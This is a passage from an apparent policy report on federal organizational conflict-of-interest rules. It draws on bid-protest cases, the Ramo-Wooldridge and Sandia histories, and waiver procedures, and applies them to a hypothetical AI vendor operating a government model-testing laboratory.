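Officers do not always follow this procedure. In 2010, Immigration and Customs Enforcement invited bids for management support in its technology office, and the contracting officer relied on the bidders to report their own conflicts. ALON, the winner, reported none. But at least three of its earlier agreements with the office contained a warning that the work could cause conflicts, and the same officer had put that warning into two of them. She identified the conflict only after NetStar, a losing bidder, protested.

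NetStar took the dispute to the Court of Federal Claims, which also hears bid protests. In *NetStar-1 Government Consulting, Inc. v. The United States* (2011), Judge Allegra ruled that officials may not wait for bidders to alert them to problems evident in the agency's own records. He did not treat late discovery alone as decisive, but it left the agency needing a mitigation plan that worked.

Conflicts can also arise after award. Subpart 9.5 contains no general duty for contractors to report them, so the duty comes from agency clauses such as DOE's. Under the 2025 proposal in the Federal Register, a contractor would have five days to disclose a new or newly discovered conflict in writing and propose a response. If no acceptable response existed, the officer could terminate the contract.

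The proposal does not require disclosures that would break the law, such as securities law. If the example vendor were secretly negotiating to buy a rival, the laboratory might therefore test that rival's models for months before the government learned of the deal.

### What goes into a mitigation plan

A mitigation plan is a written, government-approved set of measures that a contractor agrees to take to reduce a conflict of interest. The 2025 proposal would make the plan part of the contract. The contractor would carry it out, and the government could review how well it did. The contractor would also have to report any failure to follow the plan, including failures by government staff.

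The contractor would have to propose an update to its mitigation plan within 30 days of any change in legal structure, subcontractors, senior management or ownership that affected the plan. The Federal Register estimates that contractors would submit 3,342 responses about mitigation plans each year, at half an hour each. That may be enough time to report a new subcontractor, but writing a plan for a $2 billion laboratory would take longer.

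A mitigation plan can also change the technical approach in a company's bid. In February 2024, a Pentagon office chose Gemini Industries for a technical support contract. After a protest, the contracting officer asked Gemini for a mitigation plan and then for revisions, according to GAO's decision on a second protest by emissary LLC, the incumbent. GAO upheld that protest in July 2025, partly because the agency had not evaluated how the plan changed Gemini's technical approach, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

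The example vendor could have the same problem. If it won the competition because of its skill at testing models, then promised that an outside firm would do all the testing, DOE would have to evaluate the outside firm's skill instead. The 2025 proposal would let an officer talk to one bidder about its plan without opening formal discussions. But if the talks changed the bidder's technical or cost proposal, the officer would have to open or reopen discussions, or drop the bidder.

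### Changing the work or the later reward

Avoidance means planning a purchase so that the conflict does not arise. One way is to remove subjective judgment from the task. The example laboratory could count how many security flaws each model finds and leave any recommendation to officials. But the proposal's list of tasks that may require judgment includes recommendations, analysis, evaluation and the preparation of requirements. These make up nearly all of job (c), advising agencies on what AI to buy, so if DOE removed judgment from the job, it would lose most of the advice it wanted from the laboratory.

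Another form of avoidance is to ask several contractors for advice, which works better if they have different interests. Three AI developers, for example, might disagree about whose model is best but all recommend that the Treasury buy a larger model.

Disqualifying a bidder also counts as avoidance. Under the proposal, the officer could exclude a company for impaired objectivity only after stating in writing that no less restrictive measure would protect the government.

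A limitation on future contracting bars a company and its affiliates from certain later contracts, which reduces the reward for bias. A laboratory has less reason to slant the Treasury's specification for a chatbot if its parent cannot sell the Treasury that chatbot. The proposal would require this remedy when a contract calls for advice that could give the contractor an unfair advantage, or when the hope of later work could bias the advice.

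The proposed standard clause has two blanks, one for the forbidden work and one for when the ban ends. If the officer wrote "AI services" in the first blank, the ban could cover nearly everything the example vendor sells to the government. If the officer instead named a single Treasury purchase, the vendor could sell the same model in the next purchase.

Giving the conflicted part of the work to an independent subcontractor is often easier to arrange before the contract is awarded, when the bidder can still include the subcontractor in its proposal.

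### Sharing information and keeping control

In a competition to build prototypes of a lightweight, mobile command center, the Air Force dealt with unequal access to information by giving every bidder the same material. All five bidders had nonpublic information from related work, so the contracting officer assembled a fuller "Bidder's Library" for them to share. It included material from a software contract held by Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), the company whose conflicts were in dispute. When SAIC's rival Lockheed protested, GAO noted in *Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025) that Lockheed had not claimed the shared material was insufficient.

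SAIC might also have lacked objectivity. The new command centers would use software that it was integrating for the Air Force, so its advice might have favored its own work. The Air Force kept control of technical direction and approvals, planned six design reviews, and told bidders that the software would not count toward meeting any requirement. GAO found these measures reasonable and denied the protest.

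The agency in the Nortel case also said that officials would check the contractor's advice, but it never explained how. The Air Force had a written engineering plan with defined review points. DOE could set up similar reviews at the example laboratory, but the reviewers would need to understand the tests well enough to notice when a laboratory employee had given the vendor's model an easier test.

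### Selling the conflicted business

A company can also remove a conflict by selling one of the businesses that create it. In November 2009, the arms maker Northrop Grumman agreed to sell its advisory business, TASC, for $1.65 billion in cash to investors led by General Atlantic and affiliates of Kohlberg Kravis Roberts. TASC had about 5,000 employees and expected revenue of about $1.6 billion that year.

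Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Completes Sale of Services Business* explained, when the deal closed the following month, that TASC's government customers also bought from other parts of Northrop. Northrop Grumman (2009) announced that the sale reflected its "desire to align quickly with the government's new organizational conflict of interest standards". The Weapons System Acquisition Reform Act had tightened those rules in May, according to Washington Technology's *Northrop to sell TASC for $1.65 billion* (2009).

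Northrop expected about $1.1 billion after taxes from selling TASC and planned to spend it on buying back shares. It forecast that the sale would have little effect on its 2010 earnings per share, so giving up TASC may have cost shareholders little.

This remedy fits the example vendor poorly. If the vendor sold the subsidiary that ran the laboratory, it would no longer be the operator. If it sold its federal sales business instead, it would still have $49.6 billion in other revenue that good test results could help. TASC was also an operating business with its own customers, whereas a laboratory subsidiary might rely on the vendor's researchers and software long after a sale, which would leave part of the conflict in place.

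The buyer could also have conflicts of interest. An investment fund with a large stake in another AI developer, for example, would be no more neutral than the vendor. Under the 2025 proposal, an officer deciding whether to recognize a new owner as the contractor would have to check for such conflicts.

### Matching the remedy to the conflict

The remedies work on different parts of the problem, so one that helps with leaked information may do nothing about biased advice.

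| Remedy | Biased ground rules | Impaired objectivity | Unequal access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove judgment from the task | Helps, if officials write the requirements | Helps | Little effect |
| Ask several advisers | Helps, if their interests differ | Helps, if their interests differ | Little effect |
| Limit future contracts | Strong remedy | Helps when the reward is a later federal contract | Stops use in the barred contracts |
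| Use an independent subcontractor | Helps, if the operator has no influence | Helps, if the operator has no influence | Helps, if only the subcontractor sees the information |
| Share information with all bidders | Does not undo influence on the requirements | No effect | Strong remedy, if bidders get it early enough |
| Build a firewall | Rarely enough, though it may help an affiliate compete later | Not enough alone | Main remedy, but may not cure a conflict involving an affiliate |
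| Sell the business | Helps with later competitions | Strong remedy, if no ties remain | Stops new leaks, not old ones |

The last entry in the firewall row is a warning from the 2025 proposal. Affiliates share owners and often executives, so they stay connected even when a firewall keeps them from sharing files. Firewalls also generally do little about biased judgment. GAO let the Air Force exclude Leidos from a cloud computing competition even though Leidos had offered both a firewall and a recusal.

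The proposal still gives affiliates one way to compete. An officer could negotiate barriers between a contractor and an affiliate that hopes to bid on a related contract later. The officer for the later contract would then decide whether the barriers were good enough. The Federal Register calls these barriers resource-intensive and reserves them for cases that benefit the government, such as by increasing competition in a narrow field.

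Frontier AI is a narrow field, so an officer might reasonably want the example vendor to compete. But only affiliates can use this option, so the vendor would have to put the laboratory in a separate company. Even then, a later officer could reject the barriers after the vendor had paid for them for years.

### The parts of a firewall

The 2025 proposal lists several elements that a firewall may contain.

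Organizational and physical separation would put the laboratory's staff in a different building from the vendor's commercial staff, under different managers. This blocks shared supervision and casual conversation. Inspectors could check the separation by comparing the organization chart with the lists of people who actually attend meetings. The separation fails if one person oversees both groups. For example, a research chief in charge of both the laboratory and the commercial chatbot would learn the secrets of both.

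Limits on workspace access keep product engineers out of rooms where they could watch a test or read a whiteboard. Badge records show who entered and when, but not what they saw. A common failure would be a badge that still works after its owner moves to the commercial division.

Limits on computer access keep those engineers from opening laboratory files. Administrators can compare the list of accounts with the list of people who need them, and check system logs to see who copied what. AI companies have an additional weak point because their employees may use AI agents that search many systems at once. An agent with access to both laboratory and company files could include a laboratory result in its answer to a product engineer.

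If laboratory employees' pay, including bonuses, does not depend on the vendor's sales, they have less reason to pass information to its product team. Auditors can check this in payroll records and share plans. But a researcher who came from the vendor with $2 million of its stock would still profit from its success, and auditors could not tell from payroll records that a tester hoped for a promotion at the vendor.

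Confidentiality agreements forbid people and companies from disclosing what they learn, and give the government or a rival grounds for action if they do. Reviewers can check that each employee signed and dated an agreement before getting access. The agreement deters deliberate leaks but does not physically prevent leaks of any kind, and it works only if somebody can detect a breach.

A good firewall also needs regular checks. Allegra cited the firewall in *LEADS Corp.*, a 2003 GAO decision, as an adequate example. The company separated its staff physically, electronically and organizationally, and had confidentiality agreements. It also trained employees continuously, controlled documents, audited the firewall twice a year and kept an up-to-date list of its contacts with the agency.

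### Firewalls in bid protests

In the Air Force competition, SAIC had a firewall between its software team and the people preparing its bid. Lockheed complained that the contracting officer had asked too few questions about it. The shared library separately dealt with the same conflict, and Lockheed had not challenged it, so any weakness in the firewall was unlikely to have harmed Lockheed. GAO therefore let the officer's decision stand without having to decide whether the firewall alone would have been enough.

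ALON had no such backup. At least four of its employees regularly used a complete budget plan that included other contractors' labor rates and estimated hours, and about a dozen more apparently had access to a plan containing NetStar's rates. The price comparison was based entirely on labor rates, and ALON won because its price was lower. The contracting officer accepted ALON's mitigation plan in January 2011 without interviewing any of the employees. GAO upheld her decision that May, but Allegra rejected the plan in September and granted an injunction.

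ALON's plan included declarations from staff who said they had not obtained or shared NetStar's information, but ALON never supplied declarations from the dozen or so employees who had access to it. Under ALON's policy, only the employees themselves knew which databases they could open. ALON described this as a double-blind firewall, but Allegra observed that it left the company unable to tell whether its employees were following the rules.

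Only one of the confidentiality agreements was dated, and agency staff had to ask ALON for missing copies after the first protest. The "firewalls" appeared to be little more than pledges that people with access would not help write bids.

Allegra compared the plan to closing the stable door after the horse had bolted. ALON's employees could not forget NetStar's prices, and the agency could hardly have made the competition fair by sending those prices to every other bidder. An appeals court upheld the ruling, according to Law360's *Fed. Circ. Backs NetStar Win In ICE Bid Protest Against Alon*.

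GAO nevertheless continued to cite its own NetStar decision as an example of a firewall that could defeat a protest, as it did in *Dell Services Federal Government, Inc.* (2018), a dispute over a technology order worth about $260 million. A mitigation plan that satisfies GAO may therefore still fail in court, and DOE would be wise to write one that meets the court's stricter demands.

The Dell case also shows that a firewall can miss someone. An employee of a partner company had sent SRA International, the eventual winner, Dell's old proposals to the Department of Education. The recipients either deleted them unopened or stayed behind a firewall, and GAO had little objection to how the department handled this. But another man who helped write SRA's bid had spent five years managing a contract to check Dell's work. He had seen confidential performance reports and analyses of what had gone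 wrong.

The department considered only whether he had passed on Dell's proprietary information. GAO upheld the protest because the department had ignored the other nonpublic information he knew. Dell did not have to prove that he had used any of it. When someone with useful inside information helps prepare a bid, GAO presumes harm to the other bidders unless the record shows otherwise.

The example laboratory's testers would know similar things about rival models. If one of them transferred to the vendor's federal sales team and helped write a bid to the Treasury, even perfect security for the laboratory's files would not protect the award. The laboratory contract could require the vendor to keep former testers off competing bids for a set period and to give the contracting officer a current list of their names.

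## Two earlier cases, Ramo-Wooldridge and Sandia

The government has already tried both bans and firewalls with companies that had a financial interest in the field they were managing. In the 1950s, the Air Force let Ramo-Wooldridge direct the engineering of its ballistic missiles on condition that the company did not build them. At Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, DOE has relied mainly on separating the laboratory from its operator's parent company.

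### The ban on supplying hardware

In February 1954, a committee chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force that its intercontinental missile project needed a new group of exceptional scientists and engineers to direct it. Its own staff had too few such people, and its scientific advisers doubted that any aircraft company had enough. The Air Force gave the job to Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company in Los Angeles.

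Under the terms in a message of August 24, 1954, Ramo-Wooldridge would provide systems engineering and technical direction but would "remain ineligible as at present for development and production" of the missile or any of its components. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960) reproduces the message. The company's staff also gave technical advice on suppliers' bids but had no voice in the final choice, according to *Air Force/Space Digest* (1964).

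The message recommended Ramo-Wooldridge partly because it had no "production and sales motive" and could therefore be objective. The example vendor would fail that test from the start because it already sells the kind of product the laboratory would study.

The ban prevented Ramo-Wooldridge from recommending a guidance system for the Atlas missile and then selling it to the Air Force. But the ban did not cover other markets, and the founders believed the company could not grow without manufacturing. *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson 2002) describes how they sought business in semiconductors, computers for industrial processes, and parts for aircraft and other kinds of missiles.

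The aircraft companies complained from the start that the Air Force was creating a powerful competitor with inside knowledge of its plans. Ramo-Wooldridge responded by walling off the missile work in a unit called Space Technology Laboratories (STL) and setting up a second headquarters at a different site. The aircraft companies kept complaining, and they withheld as much information as they could from Ramo-Wooldridge on the projects it was directing.

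That reaction would be a serious problem for the example laboratory. A rival that distrusted the example vendor could send the laboratory an older model, or send the current one with as little documentation as the rules allowed. The government would then get worse test results even if the firewall worked perfectly.

The ban also deterred companies. In October 1956, the Air Force asked 13 contractors for proposals to be the systems engineer for SAGE, its computerized air defense system, and only the electronics company RCA submitted one. Johnson attributes this partly to the hardware ban, which would have kept the winner from bidding for production contracts. Air Force headquarters rejected RCA, and the work eventually went to MITRE, a nonprofit created in 1958 to do it.

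An AI company would make the same calculation. If running the example laboratory meant a ban on all federal model sales, the example vendor would lose $400 million a year in sales. It might accept, because it would keep its other $49.6 billion in sales and gain considerable knowledge and prestige. A smaller developer that depended on federal customers would probably refuse. A strict ban could therefore leave the government with the bidders whose main conflicts lay outside federal purchasing.

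### The merger and the end of the arrangement

The ban began to weaken after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Ramo-Wooldridge got permission to build missile hardware for testing nose cones made by General Electric. STL then bid for a contract to build a lunar probe, with strong support from the technical director of the Air Force's missile organization. A launcher explosion destroyed STL's first probe in August 1958. Its next spacecraft, Pioneer 1, flew that October and set an altitude record of 80,000 miles.

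Each exception was reasonable, because the work was urgent and STL had the people to do it. But the officers who granted or supported the exceptions also benefited most from the company's skill, so they had little reason to refuse. A contracting officer at the example laboratory could come under similar pressure if the vendor's commercial engineers offered to rescue a late project.

Ramo-Wooldridge needed capital for the new business and got it from its original investor, Thompson Products, which made parts for cars, aircraft and missiles. By 1958, Thompson had put in $20 million for a 49 percent interest, according to the company history *TRW Inc*. The two companies merged on October 31, 1958, to form Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, later known as TRW. The company that directed the missile contractors now had the same owner as a business that made missile parts.

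TRW tried to solve this by making STL a separate subsidiary with its own board, chaired by the aviator Jimmy Doolittle. No TRW director or senior manager had a seat on it. The example vendor could offer much the same arrangement for its laboratory. But STL's profits still went to TRW, and STL kept winning space contracts.

Representative Chet Holifield of California held hearings in February and March 1959. Witnesses attacked STL's "intimate and privileged position" with the Air Force, while General Bernard Schriever, who had run the missile program, and TRW's executives defended it. A plan to sell STL to public investors failed because Air Force Secretary James Douglas thought any private owner would still want a profit from it. Holifield's committee concluded that STL had to become a nonprofit to keep working for the Air Force.

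The complaints mostly concerned STL's position rather than any specific biased advice. By most accounts the work was very good. The U.S. Air Force study, led by Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology, found that the arrangement had worked "extremely well" in both technical quality and speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961) argued that a profit-making company in this role could make an honest decision and still be accused of serving itself, and that the projects would suffer if the other contractors lost confidence in it.

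Johnson writes that the Millikan committee recommended converting STL into a nonprofit. The committee's report was less specific. It said the Air Force still needed outside help with planning, early design, judging proposals and monitoring progress, and that the organization providing it must be "basically non-competitive". It added that companies in such a fast-moving field competed on experimental systems and new technical approaches as well as production hardware.

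This definition would be very awkward for an AI developer. If the example vendor stopped selling models to the government, it would still compete with the companies it was evaluating, because it would still be developing new models. Even a nonprofit operator could have trouble meeting the standard if it trained frontier models under job (a) and judged other companies' models under job (b).

STL's owners wanted it to remain a profit-making business, so the Air Force sponsored a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, which was formed on June 4, 1960. Aerospace took over the space programs and some of STL's staff, but Schriever insisted that STL keep directing the ballistic missile programs. He had originally opposed converting STL to a nonprofit because he feared losing its best people. Some members of Millikan's committee also worried that a forced reorganization would push engineers into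 career decisions before they were ready.

The government would have the same difficulty if it lost confidence in the example vendor after several years. The researchers who understood the laboratory's models would work for the vendor, and some might prefer to stay with it. The government's threat to replace the vendor would be more believable if an agreement at the start specified which staff could transfer to a new operator and on what terms.

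### The influence on later rules

The ban in section 9.505-1 of the FAR closely resembles the one on Ramo-Wooldridge and uses the same name for the work, "systems engineering and technical direction." The regulation does not mention Ramo-Wooldridge, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

The move to nonprofits had a more limited effect. In 1961, the Air Force issued a policy for five nonprofits it sponsored, including Aerospace, MITRE and the RAND Corporation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the nonprofits had to open their business affairs to the Air Force, consult it before accepting work from other customers, and require trustees to disclose private interests that might conflict with their duties. The policy also warned against giving them work that private industry could do, since a nonprofit may want to expand as much as a company does.

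The current rules for FFRDCs impose similar duties but still allow an industrial firm to run a center, so the House committee's demand about STL did not become a general rule.

Max Golden, the Air Force's general counsel, described a progression in which the Air Force first gave technical management to a single manufacturer, then separated it from hardware production, and finally separated it from the profit motive. Making the example vendor the operator of an AI laboratory would repeat the first step. That may be justified if only the leading developers know how to train frontier models, but the Air Force had a similar shortage of expertise in 1954 and still insisted on the hardware ban.

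### Sandia under Lockheed Martin

Sandia followed a different model. The arms maker Martin Marietta won the contract to run it in 1993 and merged with Lockheed two years later. The operator, Sandia Corporation, was a wholly owned subsidiary. In its 2012 fact sheet, Sandia National Laboratories listed four separations between the laboratory and Lockheed Martin:

- Organization: Sandia's employees, including executives, did not work for Lockheed Martin.
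- Information: Sandia's policies restricted what staff could share with the parent.
- Performance: the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, set the laboratory's goals and judged its results.
- Finance: Sandia received no money from Lockheed Martin's profits, and the parent's fee depended on NNSA's evaluation.

The two companies also had separate boards, and their executives had different pay structures. NNSA reviewed the laboratory's conflict plan every year.

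These measures are sensible, but they did not cover the interest that the laboratory's managers and Lockheed shared in keeping the contract. In March 2009, a Sandia team presented a plan to secure an extension without competition. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014) describes the plan. Plan A was to persuade the new administration to extend Lockheed's contract by seven years, with the chance of earning twelve more. If that failed, Plan B was to help Lockheed win the competition, "including attempting to influence the evaluation criteria".

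Sandia paid three consultants, including a former member of Congress, for advice. The team drew up a list of officials and politicians who might influence the decision, and senior people from Sandia and Lockheed met the head of NNSA. In January 2009, someone warned in an email that asking Lockheed's Washington office for help would put the laboratory "in serious hot water" over lobbying. By May, Sandia had met with that office to get its support.

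In 2004, Sandia's legal counsel warned that neither Sandia nor NNSA "could tolerate even the suspicion" that the laboratory was using contract money to help in a competition. But in 2010, an official reasoned in an email that staff could spend operating money on seeking the contract extension because there was no request for proposals, and so no competition. According to another email that year, Sandia had done the same to secure its extensions in 1998 and 2003.

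The laboratory argued in its defense that the FFRDC rules encourage long relationships with the government, and that officials needed information about its performance to make a good decision. This defense has some merit, because changing operators is disruptive and the laboratory is the obvious source of information about how disruptive it would be. The inspector general answered that the plan went far beyond providing information and appeared to break a federal law against using appropriated money to lobby for a contract.

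In 2015, Sandia Corporation agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle the government's claims, without admitting liability, according to the Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015). A spokeswoman said Sandia had believed the costs were allowable, but that in hindsight it had "acted too early and too independently". Chemistry World's *Lockheed Martin subsidiary allegedly misappropriated public funds to lobby Congress* reported that the money was to come out of Lockheed's $26 million fee.

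The inspector general treated the affair as a misuse of public money rather than an OCI, and gave no example of Sandia carrying out Plan B. If Sandia had carried it out, it would have created biased ground rules in the competition for its own laboratory. The four separations would not have prevented this, because Sandia's managers could prefer Lockheed, their existing operator, without being on its payroll. They may also have been worried about their own jobs. When Honeywell later took over, it expected to keep nearly all of the roughly 10,000 staff but brought in new people at the top, according to ExchangeMonitor.

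Managers at the example laboratory could favor the vendor for the same ordinary reasons. The laboratory contract should therefore forbid them to help the vendor keep that contract, except by giving written answers to the government's questions.

### Clause H-4 and the 2019 disclosure

Honeywell took over the running of Sandia in May 2017 through a subsidiary, National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS). The contract has a special conflict of interest provision, clause H-4, which requires NTESS, its parent and its affiliates to follow an approved conflict plan and to get the contracting officer's written permission before departing from it. This clause appears in the version of the contract that the Department of Energy posted with changes up to early 2023.

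Naming the parent and affiliates is useful because much of a conflict plan concerns what they do. NTESS must also submit a disclosure each December and report any relevant change as soon as it knows the facts, with a full account within 60 days. An AI laboratory could finish a round of tests before the full account was due.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Fiscal Year 2019 Organizational Conflicts of Interest Disclosure Update Statement* (2019) describes in unusual detail how such a plan works day to day. An employee who suspects a conflict submits a form. A specialist reviews it, consults the project's manager or lead researcher, and drafts a proposal for handling the conflict. Once the manager or lead researcher approves the proposal, the system sends it to NNSA's office at the laboratory.

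The approval is the weak point, because the person who signs off on the remedy may be the one who most wants the project to go ahead. NNSA can object, but only after one person has written the remedy and another has accepted it. Sandia added the automatic notice that year because the contracting officer had asked for earlier warning.

Sandia completed 74 reviews between October 2018 and September 2019. Thirty-two concerned purchases and task orders, and 28 concerned work for other agencies, outside organizations and research partners. Eleven concerned other requests such as work authorizations, two concerned long assignments away from the laboratory, and one involved Honeywell.

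Fourteen of the reviews were listed under Honeywell and its other sites. Two subcontractors on Honeywell's team had more, with 15 listed under the arms maker Northrop Grumman and 18 under Longenecker and Associates. None of the 32 reviews of purchases and task orders was listed under Honeywell. The pattern of reviews at the example laboratory would probably be quite different, because its researchers would want to use the vendor's models every day.

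The disclosure reports 74 reviews but not their outcomes, so it does not show how often the program changed anything. The program had much more effect if Sandia stopped one project in ten than if it approved all 74 with a paragraph of standard wording.

The statement also describes an assessment that found no noncompliance. The assessment was thorough, checking every active measure for dealing with a conflict at both the New Mexico and California sites during the previous fiscal year. But the laboratory's own conflict team carried it out, after designing it with the laboratory's internal auditors, so the team was checking its own program. The statement also says the team had received an employee award for developing that program.

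The assessment also examined whether staff had followed the plan, which is a narrower question than whether the plan worked. For example, a tester could complete every form and still give the vendor's model an easier test.

### The Kansas City plant

Sandia's most serious conflict of interest under Honeywell arose because another Honeywell subsidiary runs the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes many of the weapon parts that Sandia designs. According to Honeywell's *Federal Solutions*, the plant produces about 85 percent of the non-nuclear components used in national defense systems, and the company has managed it for more than seven decades.

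When Honeywell, which ran the Kansas City plant, won the Sandia contract, the designer and the manufacturer came under one parent company. A Sandia engineer who changes a design can create work for the plant, make its job easier or excuse a part that does not meet the original requirement. The engineer may also have to say which site caused a delay. Sandia once overlooked an important requirement for a weapon's firing set until late in the preparations for production, which put the plant behind schedule, according to the Department of Energy (2025). With a single parent, each site could have a reason to judge the other leniently.

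The two sites also had close personal connections. Honeywell appointed David Douglass, a veteran of the Kansas City plant, as Sandia's deputy director. His experience was presumably useful, and the government wanted the two sites to cooperate. Sandia and the plant were working together on a faster way to develop weapons, drawing on Honeywell's commercial methods.

NNSA approved a plan for this conflict on June 7, 2019, just over two years after Honeywell took over. The approval was conditional on NTESS verifying that the measures worked. The plan had two main parts. NTESS changed the system that controls engineering authorizations, which approve design work and changes, to require a clear technical and programmatic reason in each one. It also developed a training course on conflicts of interest for the affected employees.

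Better records are a good remedy for this kind of problem. If an engineer must explain why a part needs to change, a reviewer can later compare the reason with the result. In job (b), the example laboratory could likewise have testers record why they gave a model a second attempt or more time, so that an outsider could check whether the vendor's model got such help more often.

NNSA wanted an interim measure to reduce the risk while NTESS put the plan into effect. NTESS hired Northrop Grumman to review weapon design documents for signs of a conflict, which NTESS's disclosure calls an "independent third-party review". Northrop was separate from Honeywell and, as a large defense contractor, could supply people who understood the documents, but it was also a member of the operator's team.

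Under the contract, team members must share one pool of fees and generally cannot earn a separate profit on their subcontracts, with exceptions for small businesses and some competitively awarded work. Unless an exception applied, Northrop had a financial interest in NTESS's success, and a damaging report could have reduced the fee they shared. NTESS had also chosen Northrop to do the review. This doesn't show that Northrop was lenient, but NNSA could have avoided the question by hiring a reviewer itself.

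NTESS does not appear to have published its later yearly disclosures, so it is unclear whether NNSA ever lifted the condition. ExchangeMonitor reported that the government later exercised all five of the contract's options at once, extending the contract to April 2027. That gave the laboratory stability, but NNSA could no longer withhold the next option if the Kansas City measures turned out badly.

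The example vendor's conflict would be considerably larger than Honeywell's. Nuclear weapon parts have no commercial market, and NNSA is the customer at both Sandia and Kansas City, so it can compare their records. The example vendor's conflict would also involve its private business, where the government would not ordinarily see how a test result affected sales to a bank or whether a laboratory method had improved the commercial model. A plan like Sandia's could work as well for an AI laboratory only if the vendor gave the government access to some of those commercial records.

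### Audits at other Energy Department sites

The Department of Energy's inspector general has found cases elsewhere in which rules existed but nobody made sure that contractors followed them. In 2012, it reported a similar conflict in the cleanup of two former uranium plants, at Portsmouth in Ohio and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A company called RSI held a financial interest in another contractor, VETCO, and an RSI official was responsible for reviewing and approving VETCO's work, according to the inspector general's *Allegations of Organizational Conflicts of Interest at Portsmouth and Oak Ridge* (2012).

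The Project On Government Oversight's *Energy Dept IG Finds Conflicts of Interest in Nuke Clean Up* reported that a senior RSI official working on behalf of the main contractor at Oak Ridge was in a position to approve RSI's own work. The Oak Ridge project manager denied that there was a conflict. The Portsmouth manager accepted the recommendation for a better process but thought the process should apply to every DOE site.

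According to Government Executive (2012), the auditors blamed federal officials for not making sure that contractors completed the measures they had promised. The auditors also thought officials had not fully understood what could happen when one company's employees filled positions in another. This would happen constantly at the example laboratory if the vendor lent it researchers, and an organization chart that listed only job titles would not show who employed them.

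In a more recent audit, the inspector general reported in May 2026 that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had not always obtained the conflict disclosures it needed from its consultants, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Inspector General seeks better monitoring of Pacific Northwest Lab consultants* (2026). Battelle has run that laboratory for decades, so inexperience is unlikely to have been the cause. The example laboratory would need consultants too, and an expert on frontier models may well be advising several of the companies that make them.

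## Waivers, accepted risk and outside review

Some conflicts have no adequate remedy. DOE might conclude that only the example vendor can train the models it needs, and that no mitigation plan would make the vendor a fair judge of its own products. DOE could then choose a less capable operator, or waive the conflict rules and hire the vendor.

### Waivers under section 9.503

Section 9.503 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets an agency head or a designee waive any general rule or procedure in Subpart 9.5 if they decide that applying it in a particular situation would not be in the government's interest. A waiver request must be in writing and set out the extent of the conflict, and the contracting officer must put the request and the decision in the contract file.

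The agency head may not delegate this waiver power below the head of a contracting activity, the official who runs a purchasing organization within an agency. *909.503 Waiver* delegates it to that level at DOE, and *Subpart 5109.5* does the same for the Army. The Secretary of Energy might therefore never see a waiver for a laboratory that costs $2 billion a year. Contracting officers also submit their plans for handling significant conflicts to the head of the contracting activity before inviting bids, so the same official could approve a restraint on the example vendor and later waive it.

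Section 9.503 requires little explanation. The request does not have to show that mitigation would fail, and the waiver does not need an end date. The Department of Agriculture's rule, *409.503 Waiver*, requires more. A request under that rule must name the rule to be waived, weigh the benefits and drawbacks for the government and likely bidders, explain why nobody can avoid or mitigate the conflict, and include legal advice. DOE could ask for the same without waiting for a new regulation.

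The extra detail would matter for the example laboratory. Without it, a request could be truthful but include only the fact that the operator sells AI models to federal agencies. The approving official would not learn about the $49.6 billion in other sales or how many agencies planned to choose models using the laboratory's tests.

A waiver under section 9.503, however, covers only the rules in Subpart 9.5. It would not by itself remove the restraints that section 970.0905 of the DEAR requires between the laboratory and its parent, or an FFRDC's duty to be free from conflicts. DOE would need separate authority to relax those requirements. A waiver also would not cancel the confidentiality agreements that the vendor had already signed with its rivals.

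An official can also waive one rule and keep the others. If DOE let the vendor test its own models, it could still require testers to record each time they allowed a second attempt. The waiver would make the arrangement lawful without making the testers more objective.

### Accepting the risk of biased judgment

The 2025 proposal, which is not yet in force, would add an easier option for impaired objectivity. According to the Federal Register, a contracting officer could accept some or all of the remaining risk if it were manageable and outweighed by the expected benefit of having the company do the work. *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) notes that the 2011 proposal would also have let agencies accept this risk without a formal waiver.

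Under the proposal, an officer could not accept any risk from an unfair competitive advantage, meaning biased ground rules or unequal access to information. The proposal gives no detailed reason for treating this risk differently from the risk of biased advice. A plausible reason is that the government bears much of the harm from biased advice and can decide how much to tolerate, while unfair competition also harms other bidders, who have not agreed to it.

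The only way to proceed with an uncured competitive advantage would be a waiver, which the proposal would make somewhat harder to get:

| | Current waiver | Waiver under the 2025 proposal | Accepted risk under the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Agency head or designee, no lower than the head of a contracting activity | The same | Contracting officer, unless the agency requires higher approval |
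| Conflicts covered | Any type | Any type, but never for a whole class of contracts | Impaired objectivity only |
| What the decision must rest on | The extent of the conflict and the government's interest | The same, plus why other remedies are inadequate or not feasible | A benefit greater than the risk, and a manageable risk |

Risk would count as "manageable" if mitigation left only a minimal amount, or if the agency had enough oversight to control it. Because either condition is sufficient, an officer could accept a large risk of biased testing at the example laboratory by pointing to government reviewers. The introduction to the Federal Register notice describes the option more cautiously, as one for cases in which the risk to performance is low. The final rule should probably require both minimal remaining risk and enough oversight to control it.

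The risks of hiring the vendor are also hard to weigh against the benefits, which are much easier to see. Suppose slanted tests raised the vendor's federal sales by a tenth. Agencies would spend an extra $40 million a year on models they might not otherwise have chosen. That is only 2 percent of the laboratory's budget, and an officer could reasonably think the country's best researchers are worth that. But the figure excludes the harm that could follow if a tester plays down a serious security flaw, which nobody can reliably estimate in advance.

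Job (b), testing models, is the best candidate for accepted risk. Job (c), advising agencies on what to buy, mostly would not qualify, because the proposal treats purchasing recommendations by a potential supplier as biased ground rules. An officer also could not accept much of the conflict in job (a), training models, because it concerns information.

The proposal would also let an agency head lift an existing limitation on future contracting. If rivals had chosen not to bid because of that limitation, lifting it years into the contract would be as unfair to them as softening it before award.

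### Who can object

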